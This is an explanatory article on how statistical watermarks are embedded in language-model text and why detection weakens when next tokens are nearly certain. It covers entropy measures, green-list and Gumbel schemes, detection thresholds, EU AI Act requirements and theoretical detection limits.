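# Watermarking language models when the next token is nearly certain

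## How a text watermark hides a signal in random choices

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output that readers cannot notice but software with the right key can measure. Older methods, from the mid-2000s, edited existing text, and their marks were easily destroyed. After the release of ChatGPT, researchers began adding the watermark while the model generates the text, as Sander, Chang and colleagues recount in *TextSeal* (2026). A language model chooses each word partly at random, and these newer watermarks tie the random part to a secret number, without adding hidden characters or extra words.

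### From a prompt to the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

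Here lₖ is the logit of token k and pₖ is its probability of coming next. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two alternatives to random sampling are greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, and beam search, which extends several candidate continuations and keeps the one with the best overall score.

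Two common settings change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature is a number that divides every logit. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5 the logits double and the shares become roughly 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so the most probable token is chosen more often. Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their shares add up to at least p, then drops the others and rescales. With p at 0.9 and the original temperature, the first two tokens remain, because together they hold 91 per cent, and their shares become 73 and 27 per cent. The next-token distribution is the result of applying both settings. A low temperature or a low p makes the draw less random, which leaves less randomness for a watermark to use.

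### Key, sampling rule and detector

The watermark gets its random values from a pseudorandom function, which uses the secret key and the last few tokens to assign a value to each candidate for the next token. The same key and tokens always give the same values, so the provider can recompute them, but nobody without the key can tell them from true randomness.

A sampling rule then combines these values with the next-token distribution so that the chosen tokens have higher values than they would by chance. Some rules raise the probability of tokens with high values, which is called tilting. Others, such as the Gumbel watermark and Google's SynthID-Text, use the keyed values instead of the ordinary random draw and leave the probabilities unchanged on average.

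The last part, the detector, recomputes each token's value in a finished text from the key and the preceding tokens, converts each value into a score, and adds up the scores. The total stays near a known average in unwatermarked text and rises above it in watermarked text. The detector doesn't run the language model, so it is fast and takes little compute, and a provider can share it without sharing the model.

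Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of die rolls. The game would feel the same to the players, but anyone who had a record of the moves and knew the digits could check whether the two matched. The comparison fits schemes that only replace the source of randomness. Tilting also slightly changes the tokens' probabilities.

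### The green-list watermark, step by step

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known tilting scheme, which is also the easiest to follow. At every position in the text, the software does the following.

1. It runs the model on the text so far and obtains a logit for every token.
2. It hashes the preceding token, which means scrambling it into a number by a fixed recipe, and uses that number to start a random number generator.
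3. With the generator it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the remainder.
4. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and applies softmax.
5. It samples the next token from the altered probabilities.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ before softmax normalises the weights into probabilities. With δ = 2 the factor is about 7.4, which raises the green tokens' share of the probability from, say, a quarter to about 71 per cent. Since the split depends on the preceding token, a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". No word is favoured everywhere, so a reader can't spot the watermark by looking for particular words.

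Kirchenbauer and colleagues begin with a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether. It is simple to analyse but produces poor text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the model cannot write it if it is red. The softer version instead adds a constant δ to the logits of green tokens. This bonus has a large effect on the choice when many tokens have similar logits, but when one logit is much higher than the rest, the model usually picks that token whatever its colour.

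To detect the mark, the software rebuilds the lists and counts. Let T be the number of tokens and G the number that are green. Someone who writes without regard to the lists lands on green with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The z-score is the distance between the actual and the expected count, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

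In the paper's opening example, a model continues a prompt with 36 watermarked tokens, at γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. On average, 9 of them would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, but 28 are green. The formula therefore gives a score of (28 − 9) / 2.6, or about 7.3 (the paper gives 7.4). An unwatermarked continuation of the same prompt, 56 tokens long, scores 0.31.

In the public version of the scheme, anyone with the hash function can run the detector, but they can also work out which words to swap to defeat it. The private version hashes a secret key along with the preceding tokens, so only someone with the key can rebuild the lists.

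The choice of h, the number of preceding tokens to hash, trades security against robustness to editing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, an attacker who wants to map every list by brute force has to submit V^(1+h) tokens to the detector. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 125 trillion at h = 2. Mapping only the lists that follow common words takes far fewer. But a larger h makes the watermark easier to damage, because editing one token changes the lists for the next h tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest an h of 2 or 3 for this simple design. The watermark can still survive a fair amount of editing. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, under the harsh version with h = 1 and γ = 0.5. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way can remove at most 400 green tokens. That leaves at least 600, compared with the 500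 expected without a watermark, for a z-score of at least 6.3.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A p-value converts the z-score into the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least this high. For the 56-token text above, it is 0.38, which is unremarkable. For the watermarked text, it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The p-value is not the probability that a person wrote the text, which also depends on how common watermarked text is.

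Whoever runs the detector has to pick a threshold. At z = 4, the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, is 3 × 10⁻⁵ in theory, or about one in 33,000. The provider can fix this rate in advance without knowing anything about the model. But the miss rate, the share of watermarked texts that the detector fails to flag, depends on the length of the text, the strength of the tilt and what the text is about.

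Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured both by having OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles for about 200 tokens. With γ = 0.5, about 100 of those tokens would be green by chance, and the threshold of 4 corresponds to a little above 128 green tokens. At δ = 2, the watermarked texts averaged 159.5. The table gives the miss rates for about 500 texts per setting, with ordinary random sampling.

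| Bonus δ | Missed at threshold z = 4 | Missed at threshold z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A stronger tilt lets the detector catch more watermarked texts, and a stricter threshold makes it miss more when the tilt is weak. The same runs produced no false positives, but none would be expected in about 500 texts at a theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000. The case for a low false positive rate therefore depends on the theory, which assumes that the colours of different tokens are independent. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random choice. The paper's remedy is to count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

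The false positive rate needs to be this small because most text a detector scans is likely to carry no watermark. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) work through a case with a million documents, of which one in a thousand is watermarked. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others produces 900 correct flags and 999 false ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right. At the false positive rate for z = 4, with the 90 per cent unchanged, the false flags fall to about 30. Near-certain text is difficult largely because its watermark signal is weak, and lowering the detector's threshold to compensate would wrongly flag the work of many writers.

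### Why providers mark text, and which of them do

The early motives for watermarking mostly concerned misuse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues list election manipulation by automated accounts, fake news and cheating on written work. They add that developers want to keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta, also want to detect distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, when it is done without permission.

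Providers of generative AI have also had a legal reason to watermark since 2 August 2026, when Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act began requiring them to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the code, which is voluntary. They ask signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and acknowledge that the mark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. On 18 November 2026, the Commission counted 103 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

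The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 exempt source code, translations, standard editing and short outputs such as captions from the duty, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The exemption for code matters a good deal for low-entropy text, because code is among the hardest kinds of text to watermark. Another firm, William Fry, reads the guidelines as exempting code because it is a technical output that is unlikely to mislead people, and not because it is hard to watermark. On that reading, a separate explanation of the code in ordinary language would fall under the duty again.

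Signing the code is a commitment, but it does not show that a provider is running a text watermark. Two large providers have publicly confirmed that they use one.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google built SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024, and its researchers believed this was the first large-scale deployment of such a watermark. Google DeepMind said the watermark covered the Gemini app and web experience. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, Google staff first said that text from Google's programming interface doesn't carry the watermark, then corrected themselves in August 2026 and said it does. They later added that there is no public tool for checking text from Google's hosted models.

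Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the AI Act. By early December its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, worldwide and through cloud partners. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some others. The page warns that, for several older models, the mark may not appear reliably if a user changes the temperature or top-p setting.

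It is unclear whether OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text. The company has signed the code, but the marks described in its statement on the code are for images, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that its watermarking focused mainly on images and audio.

### Choices that could have gone otherwise

Before describing any algorithm, Kirchenbauer and colleagues raise a caveat by asking whether a person or a model wrote two short sequences, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the line of code `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`.

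Token colours cannot show whether a watermarked model or a person wrote a passage when each token is nearly certain. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", nearly all the probability is on "dog". A watermarked model will almost certainly write "dog" whether the hash made it green or red, and so will a person who knows the sentence. Because the two texts have the same tokens, they have the same green count and z-score. A hundred tokens this predictable would contain about 100γ green ones with the watermark on, the same number expected by chance with it off.

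If the watermark forced a green token anyway, the sentence about the fox would end with an odd animal, and replacing `i++` in the loop could leave a program that never stops or does not compile. Anthropic makes the same point with "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" fits, so the watermark has no choice to influence. The watermark can only put its signal in choices that could have gone otherwise, and low-entropy text like this has very few of them.

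## What "low entropy" means and where it occurs

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. Papers on watermarking use at least five versions of it, and the same distribution can have low entropy under one version and high entropy under another.

### Five measures of the same choice

The standard version is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy (H) is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token is certain and ln N when N tokens are equally likely. A distribution with entropy H is as uncertain as a choice among e^H equally likely tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 10.8 nats.

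Min-entropy is −ln of the largest probability in the distribution, so it depends only on the top token's probability. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory of watermarking on min-entropy. Its low-entropy range covers every distribution whose top token has a probability of at least one half, or equivalently a min-entropy of at most 0.69 nats.

Rényi-2 entropy is −ln Σₖ pₖ². The sum is the probability that two independent draws produce the same token, so Rényi-2 entropy is the natural measure of accidental matches. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, use it for watermarks that give each user a separate key, where an innocent user's key can match a text by chance.

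Kirchenbauer and colleagues devised spike entropy for the green-list watermark:

S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + z pₖ)

Here z is a constant called the modulus, not the z-score. The denominator reduces the contribution of large probabilities, so the sum is lower when one token has most of the probability. Spike entropy ranges from 1/(1 + z), when one token has all the probability, to N/(N + z), when N tokens share it equally, so it never reaches 0. It is used in a bound on the expected number of green tokens, where the watermark's settings determine z. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, z is 0.76 and spike entropy ranges from 0.57 to nearly 1. In the news experiment with those settings, OPT-1.3B averaged 0.807, the value for an equal choice among about three tokens.

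Surprisal is −ln p for the token that the model wrote. Unlike the other four measures, it can be calculated only after the model has chosen a token. The surprisals in a text add up to −ln of the probability of the whole text, which some papers call the text's empirical entropy.

The table gives the measures for three distributions: a fair choice between two tokens, a 99:1 choice between two tokens, and a distribution in which one token has a probability of 90 per cent and forty others have 0.25 per cent each.

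| Choice | Shannon | Min-entropy | Rényi-2 | Spike (z = 1) | Surprisal of a less likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| 99:1 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.507 | 4.605 |
| 90% and 40 × 0.25% | 0.694 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.573 | 5.991 |

The surprisal of the top token equals the min-entropy. In the 99:1 choice, about four fifths of the Shannon entropy comes from the unlikely token, which the model picks once in a hundred times. A run of 100 such choices has an entropy of 5.6 nats, but 37 per cent of the time the model picks the likely token at every step, and the text then has a total surprisal of 1.0 nats. An individual text can therefore have much less surprisal than the average for its prompt.

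The fair choice and the 90 per cent choice have the same Shannon entropy to within a thousandth of a nat, but the green-list watermark is weaker in the 90 per cent choice. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, it produces a green token about 69 per cent of the time in the fair choice and about 64 per cent of the time in the lopsided one, compared with 50 per cent without a watermark. The increase over 50 per cent is more than a quarter smaller in the lopsided choice.

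Min-entropy can also be misleading in the opposite direction. Suppose one token has a probability of one half and the other tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary share the rest equally. This distribution falls within the low-entropy range of Tsur and colleagues, yet its Shannon entropy is 6.1 nats, the same as a uniform choice among more than 400 tokens. They chose the range because they designed their theory for the worst distribution in it, and limiting the top token's probability suits that purpose, but a top-token probability of at least one half is a loose standard for calling ordinary text low-entropy.

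### One token, one text, one answer

People also use "low entropy" for different amounts of text. It can describe a single position where the next token is nearly certain, like "Obama" after "Barack", a text that consists mostly of such positions, or a prompt that has only one likely response.

By the chain rule of probability, the entropy of a whole response is the sum of the next-token entropies at each position, each averaged over everything the model might have written before it. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, estimate this sum for each prompt by sampling four responses and looking at 100 tokens. In their example, a request for a dreamy haiku about a trail in California allows a much wider range of responses than the question "Where is Mount Whitney?"

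If one response has nearly all the probability, every token in it must be near-certain, but a response can be improbable even when every token in it is near-certain. If the most likely token at each of 1,000 positions has a probability of 99 per cent, the most likely text has a probability of only about 4 in 100,000. If each position is a 99:1 choice between two tokens, the total entropy is 56 nats.

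A request for the first 200 digits of pi has one correct response. Its digits appear many times in training data, so a large model is nearly certain of each token, and the response as a whole has almost no entropy. The entropy also depends on the model. A small model that has memorised only 50 digits spreads its probability over ten candidates for each later digit, with an entropy of up to 2.3 nats per digit, which makes its text easier to watermark but also incorrect.

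Suppose a model makes up a report of 200 coin flips, written as a list of H and T separated by commas. Each letter and comma is one token, and the model chooses each letter with equal probability. All 2²⁰⁰ possible reports are then equally likely, and the flips have 200 × 0.693, or about 139 nats, of entropy. The commas, which make up about half the tokens, are nearly certain. Since the top probability for each letter is exactly one half, every position in the list falls within Tsur and colleagues' low-entropy range, even though the report has plenty of entropy for a watermark. If the user instead supplies the results and asks for a copy, the same letters have almost no entropy.

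A code file can have many equally likely versions even when most of its tokens are nearly certain. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and fifty variable names of one token each, and the model picks each name from eight equally likely options where it first appears. Later uses of a name are nearly certain, and so is most of the syntax. The fifty choices contribute 50 × ln 8, or about 104 nats of entropy. If the other 950 tokens average 0.01 nats, they add fewer than 10. The average is about 0.11 nats per token, only twice the entropy of a 99:1 choice, but the file has around 10⁴⁵ equally likely versions. If the user specifies the names, nearly all of those versions are ruled out.

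The wording of a response can vary even when the answer is nearly certain. For example, there are many ways to say that Mount Whitney is in California, unless the user asks for only the name of the state. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens set the plan of a solution. Many of the others only vary the phrasing or the way a calculation is set out.

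### How often models are nearly certain

Low-entropy positions are common. Tsur and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on finance questions and code completion. At over 90 per cent of positions, the top token had a probability of at least one half. In their charts for the chat version of Llama 2, the share was 90 per cent for the finance answers and 93 per cent for the code. These shares include positions where the top token's probability was 51 per cent as well as those where it was 99.9 per cent, so they don't measure how often the next token was nearly certain.

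Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. The model was solving problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64 per cent of the tokens. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.01 nats when their probabilities are about 99.87 and 0.13 per cent. Only 20 per cent of tokens were above 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin flip. The most predictable tokens were the ends of words, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, while the least predictable were connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could take another direction.

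Other reasoning models have the same skew. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, the 60 per cent with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to total entropy. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that in two large collections of mathematical reasoning, only one token in 200 exceeds about 1.6 nats, the entropy of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

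Small base models, which have been trained only to predict text, are much less certain. Li and colleagues found that average entropy fell from 3.80 nats per token in GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 2.34 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, across a series of three that also included Pythia-410M. This is equivalent to going from about 45 equally likely options to about 10. The comparison is rough because the models divide text into tokens differently. However, entropy fell even though the vocabularies grew from about 50,000 to 152,000 tokens, and a larger vocabulary should raise entropy because it usually packs more text into each token. Shannon entropy was about 1.6 times Rényi-2 entropy in all three models, so the distributions stayed about equally lopsided as they narrowed.

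Code is more predictable than prose on average. In *WaterMod*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) found that short Python programs and school-level mathematics word problems both had lower mean Shannon entropy and mean spike entropy than continuations of news articles. The gap of three percentage points in Tsur and colleagues' figures is modest given that code is usually described as a special case, perhaps because answers about finance are also fairly constrained. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) also counts translation and summarisation as difficult tasks, since the source text determines much of what the model can write.

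Memorised text can be low-entropy whatever its subject. Kirchenbauer and colleagues examined the watermarked news continuations that their detector had missed and found that the model had typically reproduced human-written text word for word, or nearly so.

These measurements all come from open models, most of them small. They show that the skew is common, but the exact shares may differ in the much larger commercial models that now watermark their text.

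### Why post-training lowers entropy

A base model learns to predict text by many writers, so it has to spread probability across many possible continuations. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers and so moves probability towards their wording and format. They may then train it on preferences, raising the probability of responses that raters liked relative to ones they rejected. Both steps reward the model for concentrating probability on a favoured kind of answer, normally without rewarding it for keeping equally good alternatives available.

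Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with what they call the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, post-trained models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than that of their base models, a loss of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The largest differences were at the start of the output, where the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2 (from about 2.5 nats of entropy to 0.2).

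They also followed one publicly released model through its training stages on a story-writing task. The branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.17 after either of two common methods of preference training. Preference training sometimes causes the larger drop. In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, it cut the factor by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for fine-tuning. In the 7-billion version, fine-tuning cut the factor by 42.3 per cent and preference training by 20.5 per cent.

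Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model into narrow paths that the base model already contains. To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B generate text, with a smaller post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of its next token. Most of these words came near the beginning of the text, and the branching factor fell. A few opening words in the style of an assistant can therefore narrow what follows, although post-training may also have other effects.

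Entropy also falls on questions that have no right answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports how models choose when they pick a number. A perfectly even choice among thirty numbers has 3.40 nats of entropy, and the base version of OLMo-2 7B came within 0.06 nats of that. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, lowered the entropy in every pair of models measured, and some models then gave the same number almost every time. The favourite differed between models, and the base model's answers did not indicate which number it would be. A post-trained model's made-up coin flips may be just as uneven. If one side had a 90 per cent probability on each flip, the 200 flips would have 65 nats instead of 139.

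On multiple-choice exam questions, Yang and colleagues found that Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a lower branching factor than ordinary post-trained Llama models. This was true at every length examined, so the reasoning models' longer outputs do not explain the difference. Reasoning models are produced with reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can check, and this training seems to leave the location of the uncertain tokens largely unchanged. After Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-14B base model this way, 86.67 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as for the base model.

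Entropy also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. Yang and colleagues showed that the model's own text causes this decline. When they replaced that text with random tokens partway through, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. In a planning task, a message that disrupted part of the plan also made the next step less predictable, though less so in heavily post-trained models. The later parts of a long answer without such disruptions may thus offer a watermark less choice per token than the opening.

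### What temperature and truncation remove

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TTMARK* that deployed systems rely heavily on temperature, top-p and top-k truncation (which keeps only the k most probable tokens) to improve their output, and that these decoding settings also reduce entropy. Neither truncation nor a temperature below 1 can raise the entropy of a next-token distribution.

How much a lower temperature or top-p truncation reduces entropy depends on the distribution's shape. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens, so 99:1 becomes 9,801:1 and the Shannon entropy drops from 0.056 to 0.001 nats. Neither this change nor top-p truncation at 0.9 affects a 50:50 choice, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A distribution with one token at 90 per cent and forty at 0.25 per cent each has the same entropy, but top-p truncation at 0.9 leaves only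 the first token, so the entropy falls to zero.

Truncation removes little probability when the least likely tokens hold little of it. In the number-picking experiment, it moved a median of 3.5 per cent of the probability, too little to be the main reason the models kept picking the same numbers.

Low temperature and truncation together can make a base model about as predictable as a post-trained one. Yang and colleagues measured six Llama-based models on science and mathematics exam questions, using a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and found branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35 (0.21 to 0.30 nats per token). The branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version.

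## Why detection weakens as entropy falls

A watermark raises the average token score, but individual scores also vary by chance, with or without a watermark. As the next token becomes more predictable, the increase shrinks while the chance variation stays about the same, so the detector needs a longer text to distinguish the increase from chance. How much longer depends on the watermark, but every design needs some additional text.

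### A fair choice and a 99:1 choice

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at every step, independently of its earlier choices. The odds are always 50:50 in one text and always 99:1 in another. How long must each text be for its average z-score to reach 4?

With the green-list watermark at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, both tokens are green at a quarter of the steps and both are red at another quarter, so the bonus changes nothing there. At the remaining half, one token is green and the other is red. In the 50:50 text, the bonus then raises the green token's probability to e²/(e² + 1), or 88.1 per cent. The overall share of green tokens is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.690, and the average z-score after T tokens is

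z = (0.690T − 0.5T) / (0.5√T) = 0.381√T

The average z-score reaches 4 at about 110 tokens. In the 99:1 text, the bonus has much less effect. It raises the likely token's probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent when only that token is green, and the unlikely token's from 1 to 6.9 per cent when only that one is green. The average of 99.9 and 6.9 is 53.4 per cent, so the overall green share is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.534 = 0.517. The average z-score is now 0.034√T, which reaches 4 at about 13,800 tokens, or roughly 10,000 English words.

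The Gumbel watermark gives every candidate token a keyed number u between 0 and 1 and uses these numbers for the random draw. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) describes and tries to improve Aaronson's detector, which gives the chosen token a score of −ln(1 − u). In unwatermarked text, this score has an average and standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text, a chosen token with probability 1/n has an average score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, because its u behaves like the largest of n random numbers.

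For the fair choice, that average is 1.5, an increase of 0.5, so z = 0.5√T, which reaches 4 at 64 tokens. In the 99:1 text, the unlikely token averages 5.19 but appears only once in a hundred steps, and the likely token averages 1.0065 (the sum extends smoothly to values of n that are not whole numbers). The average is therefore 0.01 × 5.19 + 0.99 × 1.0065 = 1.048, so the text needs about 6,900 tokens to reach the same z.

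At these lengths, roughly half the texts would fall below the threshold. The detector catches nearly all of them once the average z-score is about 6, which takes 2.25 times as many tokens. The figures also rely on a normal approximation to the total score, which is rough for 64 Gumbel scores. The true false positive rate at that length is about 2 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 under the approximation.

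### Why the length grows as 1/h²

Let d be the average increase in a token's score, measured in standard deviations of the unwatermarked score. After T tokens, the total increase is Td. The chance variation in the total grows only as √T, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. The average z-score is therefore d√T, and reaching a threshold z takes

T = (z/d)²

tokens. If d is proportional to the entropy per token, h, the length is proportional to 1/h². Halving the entropy makes the required text four times as long.

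A scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir shows why d should depend on entropy at all. It rewrites each token as binary digits and draws a keyed number y between 0 and 1 for each digit. It writes a 1 if y is below p, the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise. The score is −ln y for a 1 and −ln(1 − y) for a 0, which again averages 1 in unwatermarked text with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text, the average is

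1 − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 1 + h

The increase equals the Shannon entropy of the digit. If each choice in the example is one digit, this scheme needs about 33 tokens at 50:50 and about 5,100 at 99:1.

In *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived the length of text this scheme needs for any pair of error rates, assuming independent scores and a normal approximation. The length is a constant divided by h², and the constant grows as the permitted error rates shrink. They also found that using binary digits increases the required length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs about 16 digits per token, and spreading a token's entropy over those digits makes the required text about 16 times as long.

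The proportionality is only approximate for the other two watermarks. Entropy falls by a factor of 12.4 between the fair choice and the 99:1 choice, so under the 1/h² rule the text would have to be 153 times as long. The actual factor is 125 for the green list and 107 for the Gumbel watermark. Chen and colleagues use the same linear approximation for low-entropy text.

The rule also explains why near-certain tokens weaken detection. The code file from the previous section has fifty variable names, each chosen from eight options, and 950 other tokens that average 0.01 nats. Under the Gumbel watermark, each name raises the total score by 1.72 on average, and the other 950 tokens together add about 8. The total increase is about 94, and dividing by √1,000 gives an average z-score of only 3. If the detector could score only the fifty names, the average z-score would be about 12. The z-score for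 the whole file is lower because the predictable tokens add most of the noise but very little signal.

### The spike-entropy theorem and its test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a version of this relationship for the green-list watermark. If the average spike entropy of a text is at least S, with the modulus set to (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ), then the expected number of green tokens G satisfies

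E[G] ≥ T × S × γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

The theorem assumes that the green lists are truly random and that the model samples each token from the altered probabilities. When one token is certain, spike entropy is at its minimum and the right-hand side is exactly γT, the number of green tokens expected by chance.

At the average spike entropy in the news experiment, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 142.2 green tokens out of 200. The measured average was 159.5. The theorem also limits the standard deviation to 6.41 tokens, so a text of average entropy should fall below the detection threshold of about 128, and be missed, at most 1.4 per cent of the time. Using the measured average instead of the guaranteed minimum lowers the predicted miss rate to about 5 in 10 million.

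But the actual miss rate was 1.6 per cent, because some texts had unusually low entropy. All eight misses were in the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, where the miss rate was about 6 per cent. The detector caught all of the other 375 or so texts.

Two of the failures show how this happens. In one, the model wrote an ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a spike entropy of 0.62 and a z-score of 2.40. In the other, the model repeated a footballer's quotation from the original article. The output's spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum of 0.57, and its z-score was −1.13. The model produced nearly the same passage with the watermark off.

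The theorem gives a lower bound on the green share, and the bound is loose when the odds are lopsided. For the 99:1 choice, the bound is 50.6 per cent, while the exact share is 51.7 per cent. Using the bound to estimate how much text detection needs gives about 115,000 tokens, when 13,800 are enough.

### A limit on every distortion-free watermark

Better scores and sampling rules can reduce the amount of text needed to detect a watermark, but only up to a point. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit that holds for every distortion-free watermark, whatever its detector. The paper treats a whole response as a single choice among possible responses, so the result does not require the tokens to be independent.

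Let ρ(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let α be the highest false positive rate the provider accepts for any text. A person without the key might write x, so the detector may flag x under at most a fraction α of keys. The probability that the model writes x and the detector flags it is therefore at most α. It is also at most ρ(x), since the model has to write x in the first place. Adding up over all answers, the detector catches at most Σ min(ρ(x), α) of the model's responses, and the miss rate is at least

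Σ (ρ(x) − α), over the answers with ρ(x) > α

Suppose a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and ten other answers 1 per cent of the time each, and the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Each of the eleven answers can add at most 1 percentage point to the detection rate, so no distortion-free watermark can make more than 11 per cent of the responses detectable. A stricter false positive rate of 0.1 per cent lowers the limit to 1.1 per cent. If the model always gives the same answer, the detector catches watermarked responses no more often than it flags a person who writes the same thing.

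*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that reaches the limit. In the example, it would assign a separate 1 per cent of the shared random number's possible values to each of the eleven answers, ten unlikely and one likely. The detector flags an answer only when the random number falls in that answer's own slice. The remaining 89 per cent of values also produce the likely answer, but the detector never flags it in those cases, because people who wrote that answer themselves would then be flagged more often than the permitted error rate allows. The paper gives a celebrity's name as an example of text that is hard to mark for this reason.

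The limit is much less severe for responses that can vary. At the false positive rate for z = 4, about 3 in 100,000, every response could be detectable if the model had about 32,000 equally likely answers, or 10.4 nats of entropy in the whole response. The code file has about ten times as much entropy, so the limit permits nearly perfect detection of a text that the ordinary Gumbel detector would usually miss.

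Reaching the limit usually requires a detector with access to the model. Huang and colleagues' optimal detector reruns the model with the same prompt and key, and checks whether it gets the same text. They suggest using it to screen training data, where both prompt and response are available. They prove that without access to the model, the best possible design raises the miss rate by at most about 37 percentage points (1/e). This increase becomes negligible as the number of likely answers grows. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it is at most 37 points for 100 equally likely answers and less than 0.01 points for 1,000.

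He et al. show that a detector can reach the limit without knowing the model if the provider can tailor the distribution of the shared random values to the model's output. The limit itself stays the same. Their proof concerns whole texts, and adapting it to generate text one token at a time requires further approximations.

### What distortion and extra demands do to the limit

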